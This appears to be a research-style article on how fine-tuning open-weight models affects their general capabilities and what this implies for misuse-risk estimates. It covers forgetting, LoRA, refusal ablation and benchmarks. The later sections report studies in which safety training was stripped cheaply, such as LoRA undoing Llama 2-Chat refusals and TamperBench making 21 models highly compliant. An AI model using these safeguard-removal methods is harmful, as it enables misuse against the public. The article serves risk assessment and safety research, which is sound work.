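# Lost general capability in fine-tuned open-weight AI models, and what it means for estimates of misuse risk

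## Open-weight models, their derivatives and the question of lost capability

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download, run and change. Many people who download such a model train it further, some of them to make it answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse, or to improve its performance in a dangerous field. But further training on a narrow set of material can also damage the model's existing abilities, so a modified model may be both more compliant and less competent than the original. Developers and governments that estimate how much harm a release could enable have to decide whether they can count on that damage and lower their estimates.

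### Pre-training, refusal training and release

Most of the models at issue are language models, which are neural networks that produce text. A neural network passes its input through layers of small connected processing units, and each weight is the strength of one connection. During pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training.

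Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller and usually narrower set of data or tasks. Developers do a lot of it themselves before release. They give the model example answers to imitate, or they use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This work includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests and mainly affects whether it answers. The knowledge needed to answer comes mostly from pre-training, and it can remain in a model that declines every question on the subject.

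A company that hosts a model on its own servers can add filters around it, watch for misuse and close accounts. It loses those controls when it publishes the weights. A user with a copy can switch off any external filter, change the model, run it unobserved and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. (Most of these models are not "open source" in the usual sense, because their developers keep the training code and data to themselves.)

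### Kinds of derivative

A derivative is a modified version of a released model, which is called its parent. Full fine-tuning, the most thorough way to make a derivative, updates every weight. If Φ₀ stands for the parent's weights, the derivative's weights are Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where the change ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It leaves the parent's weights fixed and trains two small matrices beside each weight matrix that the user wants to adapt. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

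W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. Take a matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, the width of OpenAI's older model GPT-3. It holds about 151 million numbers, while at rank 4 the matrices B and A together hold 98,304. For GPT-3 as a whole, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores an adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

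B is zero when training starts, so a LoRA derivative begins as an exact copy of its parent, and anyone who subtracts BA afterwards gets the parent back. The derivative itself may still lose some of the parent's abilities. While BA is in place, inputs pass through the sum of the parent's weights and BA, and even a small addition can disturb abilities that nobody meant to change.

Refusal ablation, which its users often call "abliteration", suppresses the patterns of internal activity that accompany refusals. It works without retraining, either by editing the weights or by intervening while the model runs. A derivative that no longer declines harmful requests is a refusal-removed model, whatever method produced it; its makers call it "uncensored". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models of this kind on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January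 2024 and March 2026.

Two other kinds of derivative, merges and compressed copies, are often made from somebody else's work. A merge combines the weights of two or more models with a common ancestor, without further training. 10a Labs describe people merging refusal-removed models with others to improve abilities such as reasoning. A compressed copy stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Compression can also reduce accuracy. The file a user runs may therefore be a compressed copy of a merge of two fine-tuned models, and a low test score does not show which step caused the loss.

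### Measuring what a derivative keeps

Retained capability is the derivative's score on a test divided by its parent's score on the same test under the same conditions. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes an open-weight model to draft contracts. On a test of general knowledge, the parent scores 80% and the derivative scores 72%. Retained capability is 72/80, or 0.90. The loss can be expressed as 8 percentage points or as 10% of the parent's score, and published figures use both.

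Testing the parent and the derivative under the same conditions includes giving both the same chance to reason before answering. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, found that GPT-4o gained 19% on their test when it reasoned step by step first. A comparison that let only the parent reason would therefore show a large loss that fine-tuning had not caused. The ratio also has a floor on multiple-choice tests. With ten options, guessing earns about 10%, so a derivative of the parent above that could only guess would still show a retained capability of about 0.13.

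A handful of tests recur in this field. Four of them measure general ability:

- MMLU-Pro, from Wang and colleagues, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects from law to physics, most of them with ten possible answers.
- GPQA, which *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) describes, has 448 multiple-choice questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, so hard that skilled non-experts got 34% of them right.
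- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas.
- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps each.

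When a derivative appears to have lost no capability, the difficulty of the benchmark matters. Cobbe and colleagues wrote GSM8K so that a bright middle-school pupil could solve every problem, so a strong model can lose some of its ability to reason through harder problems and still do well on it.

For harmful compliance the usual test is StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests with an automated grader, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The grader gives each reply

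score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing reply with nothing usable in it. The requests themselves are fairly easy, however. Souly and colleagues chose ones that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a derivative can score high on StrongREJECT and still be no help with work that needs an expert.

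### The argument for a discount

The case for lowering a risk estimate starts from the two factors in that formula. A model helps somebody do harm only if it answers, which Souly and colleagues call willingness, and the answer is useful. The released parent is capable but refuses to answer. Somebody has to change the model to get answers, and narrow training reduces its ability. Evaluators who measure the parent and assume that a harmful derivative can do everything the parent can will therefore overstate how much the derivative helps a malicious user.

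Early support came from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. One team had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 by translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their two experiments then showed that jailbreaks tend to reduce the capability of the model under attack. More recently, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the average loss of capability fell from 33.1% in the weakest model they tested to 7.7% in the strongest, and they advise developers not to rely on it. Jailbreaks leave a model's weights unchanged, so neither result settles how retraining affects capability.

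The discount for lost capability would apply to the parent model's full ability, not to the help the released parent gives a malicious user, which may be close to nothing. A derivative that answers every request with nine-tenths of its parent's ability is much more dangerous than a parent that refuses harmful requests.

### The opposite worry

Many evaluators fear an error in the other direction. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its own open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that the usual safety tests have "one key flaw": they examine the version that the developer released. On one set of written biology questions, gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. That score doesn't measure what the model knew. It also makes retained capability impossible to calculate, since that requires dividing by the parent's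 score, which here is zero.

Wallace and colleagues distinguish training that ends a model's refusals from training that adds ability in a particular field. A test of the parent model misses the effects of both. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. It adds that they should treat such a model as dangerous at a lower level of released capability than a model that stays on its developer's servers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise requires worst-case assessments to include malicious fine-tuning, in which evaluators themselves train a model for harmful ability to see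 how dangerous it could become.

The two worries are compatible because they often concern different tests. Most of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used contain nothing openly malicious, and gpt-oss answered them. The parent's score on such tests reflects its ability fairly well, and a derivative damaged by careless training could score lower. On openly harmful questions, the parent's score mostly reflects refusals, so almost any working derivative will score higher. An evaluator who does not check how often the parent refused cannot tell which way the estimate is wrong, and the error carries over into any estimate of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

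### Three questions about a loss

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a derivative is weaker overall, whether it is weaker at the harmful task, and whether a skilled actor could have avoided the loss. The answers can differ, as the law firm's model shows. It is weaker overall, because its general knowledge score fell from 80% to 72%. Suppose its score on a contract-drafting test rose from 50% to 65%. Its retained capability on the task the firm cares about is then 1.30, and the firm has no reason to mind the general loss. Now suppose a more careful firm starts from the same parent and also reaches 65% on contracts, but still scores 79% on general knowledge. Most of the first model's general loss was then due to how the first firm trained it, and was not necessary for the specialisation.

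A malicious user is in the same position as the law firm. General tests such as MMLU-Pro are the easiest evidence to collect, and they show whether a derivative is weaker overall. They matter for estimating risk only to the extent that the harmful task depends on the lost abilities. The derivative may be worse at a task that requires long planning or following instructions exactly, but no worse at one that draws mainly on knowledge of the field it was just trained in.

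Whether the loss was avoidable depends on who modifies the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who do not modify weights; skilled developers with a single machine and public tools; professional teams that can carry out full fine-tuning; and well-resourced actors whose means are comparable to a developer's. A loss typical of hobbyists' models may be absent from a professional team's. Wallace and colleagues report that they reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero while maintaining its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA. They had access to OpenAI's own training systems, so their result shows that a well-resourced actor can avoid the loss on such benchmarks, but it does not show how often others do.

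Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download and run without having the team's skill. Hardware limits this for the largest models, which take substantial computing power to run as well as to fine-tune. For a smaller model, one competent published derivative may affect the risk more than the average quality of a thousand poor ones.

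## How narrow training makes a model lose other abilities

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a model on something new makes it lose abilities it already had. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in small networks that learned one task after another, and for decades researchers studied it with short sequences of simple tasks. Forgetting is harder to study this way in language models, because pre-training covers so much that nobody can list the old tasks and test them all. By 2024 researchers had begun to fit scaling laws, formulas that relate forgetting to quantities such as the loss on the new data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) extended them to training that mixes in some pre-training text, but only for full fine-tuning. More recent experiments also vary the training method, and their results are harder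 to put in a single formula.

### Why new training damages old abilities

A language model uses many of the same weights to draft a contract, balance a chemical equation and translate a sentence. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights in repeated small steps. In each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text in a training example. The loss measures how little probability the model gave to the correct text, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to lower it.

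If a law firm fine-tunes a model only on contracts, the loss measures only errors on contracts. An update that improves the model's performance on contracts lowers the loss by the same amount whether or not it makes the model worse at chemistry. Pre-training data included both contracts and chemistry, so when an update harmed the model's chemistry, training on later chemistry examples soon corrected the weights. Fine-tuning on contracts alone removes this correction, so the weights can drift a long way before anyone tests the model on chemistry again.

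In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss to a mismatch between the new examples and the old ones. They say that the more consecutive steps training takes on the new task, the less likely those steps are to suit the old tasks. They add that LoRA gives no protection in principle, because the product of its two small matrices can change every entry of the weight matrix it modifies.

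### The mathematics of a small change

Let L be the model's average loss on its old tasks, and let d be the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. If d is small, then

change in L ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the old loss at the parent's weights, and H is the matrix of curvatures, which describes how quickly that slope changes in each direction. The first term is positive if the step goes uphill on the old loss and negative if downhill. The second term grows with the square of the step's length.

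Pre-training has already lowered the old loss, so the parent's weights lie near the bottom of a valley, where g is close to zero. The damage from fine-tuning then depends on the valley's curvature in the direction the weights move. Suppose g = 0, the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.3. The old loss rises by ½ × 10 × 0.3² = 0.45 if the move is in the steep direction, but by only ½ × 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.0045 if it is in the flat one. With the usual logarithmic loss, a rise of 0.45 means that the typical probability of the correct next word falls to about 64% of its former value, while a rise of 0.0045 leaves it almost unchanged. Doubling the steep step to 0.6 would quadruple the rise in loss to 1.8.

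How far fine-tuning moves a model's weights is a poor guide to how much the model has forgotten unless you also know the direction. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent can be equally far from it and differ greatly in which abilities they have lost.

Approximations of this kind hold only near the starting point. Su and Zhang (2026) tested how near in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*. They applied a simpler version of the formula, with only a first-order term, to single facts. For each fact they tracked the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. The model has forgotten the fact when the margin drops below zero. They protected 64 facts in each model, used models of 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, and fine-tuned with LoRA, mostly for 40 steps. For small changes to the weights, the predicted and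 actual changes in the margins correlated at 0.974 to 0.998.

Even so, five preregistered predictions of forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any at which they had checked the approximation. They could give a guarantee only for facts whose response to a nudge changed little during the run relative to how far the fact was from being forgotten. These made up 31% of the eligible facts, and the model forgot none of them in 44,976 trials. These results all used plain gradient descent, and with Adam, a widely used alternative, the approximation broke down after about ten steps. The formula explains well why some updates do more harm than others, but it cannot predict what a derivative model will lose by the end of a real training run.

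### Measuring drift in outputs

Since the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide, researchers often compare the outputs. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x, let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the parent gives to an output y, and π(y|x) the probability that the derivative gives to it. Then

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

with the sum over all possible outputs y. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it becomes large when the derivative gives little probability to outputs that the parent considered likely. Suppose the parent gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and the derivative gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. With the roles of the two models swapped it is about 0.37, so the order matters.

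KL divergence is directly related to the formula for the old loss. For a small weight change d, it is approximately ½ dᵀFd, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the outputs respond to weight changes in each direction. A step that barely changes the outputs therefore adds little KL divergence, even if the step is long.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that the KL divergence between parent and derivative, measured on the new task alone, predicts how much the derivative has forgotten. In their cleanest test, they trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, which lowered its accuracy on clothing. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training runs, while measures of the change in the weights accounted for 34% to 58%. In language models,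 KL divergence accounted for 71%.

Later results are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) repeated the comparison on two language models. On one dataset, higher KL divergence went with more forgetting. On a biomedical dataset, it often went with less, though there were only six data points for each combination of model and test. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also report that higher divergence did not always go with more forgetting in their experiments. An evaluator can use KL divergence to check whether a derivative model has drifted, but can't use it to calculate how much capability the model has retained.

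### Destroyed and unelicited knowledge

A lower score may mean that training destroyed the knowledge, or that the knowledge is still in the weights but the fine-tuned model no longer produces it in reply to the test's prompts. The difference matters greatly for estimates of misuse risk, because a user can recover knowledge that is still in the weights with a better prompt, but has to retrain the model to restore knowledge that was destroyed.

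*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a change in the way a model answers can be mistaken for a loss of ability. The researchers compared almost 30 derivatives with their parent models on 12 public benchmarks. The derivatives included versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that had gone through further pre-training on computer code. These models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when the questions were put in an ordinary chat format. But a model asked who had been president of the United States might answer and then continue with lines of code, so that the scoring program could not find the answer. Much of the apparent loss disappeared when the prompt began with a few worked examples. Some models trained to reason about code also lost marks because they replied with a number when the test required the letter of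 an option.

Changing the prompt is thus the simplest way to tell the two kinds of loss apart. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a fine-tuned model often misjudges which task it is being given, and that a carefully chosen prompt can recover the lost ability. The other common test is brief retraining, and Chen and colleagues cite two other 2024 studies in which it restored forgotten behaviour or knowledge. If an ability returns much faster than a model could learn it from scratch, most of it must have survived. This inference requires that the retraining material not contain the test answers, and a model that never had the ability should get the same retraining for comparison.

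These tests can show that knowledge has survived but not that it is gone, because researchers may have failed to find the right prompt. A low score is therefore a lower limit on what the derivative can do. How close that limit is to the derivative's actual ability depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of on a test.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning

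Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards answers that it writes itself. Chen and colleagues compared the two on instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 billion to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (the IFEval test), general knowledge (MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro) or Countdown, a kind of arithmetic puzzle. They then tested it on the other two tasks, on competition mathematics and on two sets of safety questions. The supervised models imitated answers from a larger Llama model, and the rest learned with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For the two largest models, the changes in percentage points were:

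| Model and new task | Supervised: gain on new task | Supervised: average loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on new task | Reinforcement: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
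| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss is an improvement. Because two of the five other tests measure safety behaviour, part of the supervised models' loss may reflect less caution rather than less competence. Even so, reinforcement learning caused almost no loss on the other tests, and it usually taught the new task about as well as supervised training did, or better.

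The explanation appears to be the source of the training answers. Imitation trains a model on text it would rarely have written itself, and large parts of its behaviour shift to fit. Reinforcement learning only reweights answers the model already gives with some probability, so the trained model tends to stay close to the original. Chen and colleagues tested two other explanations. Removing the KL-divergence penalty often used in reinforcement learning made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm, which lacks GRPO's method of scoring answers against one another, also forgot little.

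They also reduced forgetting without reinforcement learning. They trained models to imitate their own correct answers, generated anew before each pass through the data. These models matched the accuracy of ordinary supervised training, with little or no loss on other tasks. Collecting the answers only once, before training, did not have this effect. Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their small image network. When they chose the training labels that solved the new task with the least possible KL divergence, the network forgot even less under supervised training than under reinforcement learning.

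Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, saw so little difference between the two methods that they reported them together. They examined finished models from many developers, who had used different data in different amounts, while Chen and colleagues kept the starting model and the task the same. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the method matters, but the survey suggests that developers' other choices can hide its effect in practice.

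Preference training is a third method, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested one form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), on legal and medical data. Supervised training lowered their broad set of scores by 12.7% on average, and DPO under matched conditions lowered them by 2.7%. The model does not write its own answers during DPO, so training on such answers cannot be the only way to limit forgetting. DPO compares the model with its starting version throughout training, which may limit how much it changes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO, a preference method without that comparison, caused about as much forgetting as supervised training.

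### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

LoRA has a reputation for causing less forgetting than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues' 2024 paper on code and mathematics makes the claim in its title, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. One of the clearest recent results in LoRA's favour comes from *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), which reports experiments training BERT, a small and much older language model, on several tasks in turn. Full fine-tuning led to 19.9% forgetting on average and LoRA to 0.6%. But LoRA also learned less, and its final average accuracy across all the tasks was 59.5%, against 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

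A fair comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning has to hold the amount of learning constant. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) does this for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights by counting the questions the model newly got right and newly got wrong. On MMLU, the model learned 168 questions with each method, but forgot 188 with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On a medical test, it forgot slightly more with LoRA (286 questions) than with full fine-tuning (264). *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found similar forgetting with both methods, and suggests that LoRA's advantage may appear only when the new task is far from what the parent model already does well.

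In some experiments LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) reports on Qwen2.5 models trained on official clinical guidelines. Full fine-tuning lowered scores on unrelated tests by 1.9 points with a smaller training set and 4.7 with a larger one. LoRA lowered them by 6.0 points and also taught the guidelines less well. The gap was widest on IFEval. The paper cites earlier work which found that LoRA can add strong new components almost at right angles to the parent model's own. These components disrupt unrelated tasks, and full fine-tuning does not produce them. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a reasoning model trained with LoRA scored well below the fully fine-tuned version on two tests of competitive programming.

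Part of the disagreement may come from how people use LoRA. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a survey, describes research in which LoRA changed a model's outputs less than full fine-tuning did, and other research in which it was more sensitive to the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. When Thede and colleagues raised the rank of the LoRA matrices, which allows more adaptation, their models improved on legal tasks but also forgot more. LoRA's advantage therefore seems to come largely from learning less. An evaluator can't tell how much ability a derivative kept just from knowing that it was made with LoRA.

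### Data, learning rate, length and size

Fine-tuning on a small, harmless dataset can considerably reduce a model's general abilities. Riemer and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen 2.5 models on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. Across five such tasks and four model sizes, the average score on six general benchmarks fell by 15.4 points, or 25%. The training tasks call for short answers in a fixed style, while the benchmarks include writing code and following detailed instructions. The models may therefore still have some of the abilities they seem to have lost, but the experiment did not test this.

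The same study shows that most of the loss was avoidable. Replay means mixing old material into the new training data, so that training again penalizes errors on both. Riemer and colleagues did not have the original pre-training text, so they used ordinary web text instead. Adding one passage of it for each training example cut the general loss from 15.4 points to 5.4 and left the gain on the new task almost unchanged. A penalty on KL divergence from the parent model also reduced the general loss, but it limited learning by an amount that depended on its strength. The strongest penalty eliminated the general loss but also prevented most of the learning. A weak penalty combined with more replay left a general loss of 2.0 points and produced a slightly larger gain on the new task than ordinary training did.

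Replay was much less effective for the Brazilian clinical models. English web text made up half of their training mix, but it recovered only 0.5 points and reduced performance on the new task. Making the new data more general is not enough either. Thede and colleagues replaced their legal examples with a broad public collection of instructions and found no consistent benefit, as some abilities suffered less and others more. Such a collection still differs from what the model saw in pre-training. Variety may still help. In Harmon and colleagues' data, a 7-billion-weight model trained to reason about code lost 17.7% of questions, while OpenThinker3, a model of the same size trained on a broader mix of reasoning problems, lost 8.4%.

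A lower learning rate reduces forgetting but also slows learning. Chen and colleagues cut the rate tenfold for supervised training and found less forgetting, but the model did not match the higher rate's accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two.

Longer training has a less regular effect. Harmon and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models lost between 2.6% and 7.7% of questions after light training on reasoning, and between 1.3% and 28.8% after heavy training, so heavy training did not always cause a large loss. Small datasets can also cause large losses, as the 25% fall after 1,000 examples in Riemer and colleagues' experiment shows.

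The evidence on how model size affects this loss is mixed. Riemer and colleagues found that larger models lost more. A model with 1.5 billion weights lost 19% of its general score, and one with 14 billion lost 31%. The 14-billion-weight model scored slightly lower after training than the 1.5-billion-weight model did before training. Harmon and colleagues mostly found the opposite. After light training on reasoning, a 7-billion-weight model lost correct answers on 7.7% of questions, compared with 3.9% for a 32-billion-weight model. Thede and colleagues tested models of up to 80 billion weights and found no consistent relation.

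The training settings may explain some of this. Riemer and colleagues chose theirs in trial runs on a 3-billion-weight model and used them for every size, so the settings may have suited the larger models badly. In any case, the three studies give no basis for assuming that derivatives of large models have lost either more or less capability than derivatives of small ones.

### Which abilities suffer

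An average score can hide most of what has changed. Suppose a parent model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its fine-tuned derivative gets 12 of those wrong but correctly answers 10 that the parent missed. The score falls from 80 to 78 and retained capability is 0.975, although the derivative has lost 15% of the parent's correct answers. Harmon and colleagues object to such averages because knowing one fact does not make up for forgetting another, so they count the questions lost and gained separately.

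They also correct for lucky guesses. If a question has k options, and the parent and derivative score a and b as fractions, then the share of questions that should appear lost by chance alone is

(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

In the example with four options, this is 0.20 × 0.22 / 3, or about 1.5%. Subtracting it reduces the measured loss from 12% to 10.5% and the gains from 10% to 8.5%. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random.

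Corrected in this way, some of their results, as percentages of all questions, were:

| Derivative | Main training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | further pre-training on code | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | further pre-training on mathematics | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | reasoning | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| OpenMath2 8B | mathematics | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| INTELLECT-2 32B | reasoning, by reinforcement learning | 1.3 | 1.4 |

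Qwen2.5-Coder's average score barely changed, although its answers to about one question in seven switched between right and wrong. Random variation between runs can also cause such switches, but it was probably small. INTELLECT-2 differs little from its parent model, and hardly any of its answers changed.

The losses varied by subject. R1 Distill Qwen lost 18.8% of questions in the culture category, which has two tests about sport and films, but only 2.4% in science and technology, where it gained 13.3%. Its parent had not been trained to follow instructions, so much of the gain probably came from drawing out knowledge the parent already had. OpenMath2 lost 24.8% of the science questions. Although it specialises in mathematics, it also lost more multiple-choice mathematics questions than it gained.

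Thede and colleagues trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal and medical material. They tested the models with CapTrack, their set of tests drawn from 28 benchmarks, which measures what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. They reported each score as a percentage change from the original model. Supervised training on legal data lowered Llama's knowledge and skills score by 4.3% and Gemma's by 11.3%, mainly through worse mathematics and code, while Qwen's stayed stable. Llama's score fell by 29.4% in languages other than English and by 16.6% on conversations that required it to keep track of earlier turns. The ability to use long documents and software tools held up better.

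Standard benchmarks can miss such losses. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher than before on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests, a drop that someone using the model only in English would not notice.

CapTrack's overall averages are a poor basis for a capability discount, because its definition of forgetting includes changes of style and policy. After supervised training on legal data, Gemma gave much shorter answers, which lowered its verbosity score by 39.3%, and was much more likely to refuse requests that lacked some information. Neither change shows that the model knows less. CapTrack also counts it as a loss when a model becomes less likely to refuse unsafe requests, as Llama did after preference training, even though that change increases the risk of misuse.

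## What retraining a model to stop refusing costs

Someone who retrains a model to stop refusing usually wants to keep everything else it can do. Unlike the law firm, this person does not have to teach the model anything new. A small change to the weights may therefore be enough, but careless training can still ruin the model.

### Why a small change can be enough

A refusal usually starts with the first words of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares refusal-trained models with versions that lack the training, and reports that most of the KL divergence between them falls on the first few tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. Making a model without refusal training open its replies with a stock refusal also brought its safety close to that of a trained one. If refusal training mostly changes how replies begin, undoing it should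 not require much change to the rest of the model.

Zong (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for where refusal is located in the network by copying groups of weights from refusal-trained models into matching models without that training, then measuring how much refusal carried over. Most layers of a language model have an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word's information separately. Copying the MLP weights carried over at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention weights. Layers 8 to 11 were the most influential block of layers in all six searches.

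*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) examines the opposite change, adding refusals. It reports that LoRA training on only harmful requests and safe replies made models much safer with minimal effect on their general performance, while full fine-tuning on safety data alone severely degraded them. If a low-rank change can add refusals, another could plausibly remove them. The full fine-tuning result also shows that training can severely degrade a model even when all the replies it is trained on are safe.

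None of this shows that refusal is a separate part of a model that someone can remove on its own. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites work in which fine-tuning weakened safety even after researchers froze the weights most closely tied to it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence is compatible with shallow safety training in selected models and settings, but does not prove that safety as a whole is an added filter. A change to a model can still be small even if it is spread across many weights.

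Heavy training on harmful answers can damage a model's other abilities as well as remove its refusals. After the model starts to comply, its wording still differs from the training examples, so the loss stays above zero and the weights keep changing. Further training pulls the model towards the style, length and mistakes of those examples. The model can therefore keep losing abilities long after it has stopped refusing and compliance has no room left to rise.

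### An early result: Llama 2-Chat

One of the early measurements showed no loss of general capability. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained Meta's 70-billion-weight chat model for less than $200. The original refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the retrained version refused 5. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Retained capability, the retrained score divided by the original, was therefore about 1.02 and 1.01, which is best read as no change.

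Both tests are multiple-choice, so they could not show whether the model had become worse at writing long answers or following detailed instructions. The result also came from one team's successful method, so it does not show how often less careful attempts damage a model. OpenAI's later result with gpt-oss does not show this either.

### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched much more systematically in *TamperBench*, testing 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Some had been through instruction training and some had not, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Of the nine kinds of tampering the team applied, six were forms of harmful fine-tuning, and two used only harmless data, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. The ninth changed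 the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing its weights.

For each combination of a model and a kind of fine-tuning, the researchers ran 40 trials with different training settings, using a program that searched for the highest StrongREJECT score. They then discarded every trial in which the MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 10% of the original model's score, and kept the remaining trial with the highest StrongREJECT score. Qwen3-8B scored 59% on MMLU-Pro before fine-tuning, so its score could fall to about 53% and the trial would still qualify.

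All 21 models became highly compliant within that cap, with worst-case StrongREJECT scores above 0.74. These scores were between 0.86 and 0.90 for the unhardened models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more compliant, with minimal loss of capability.

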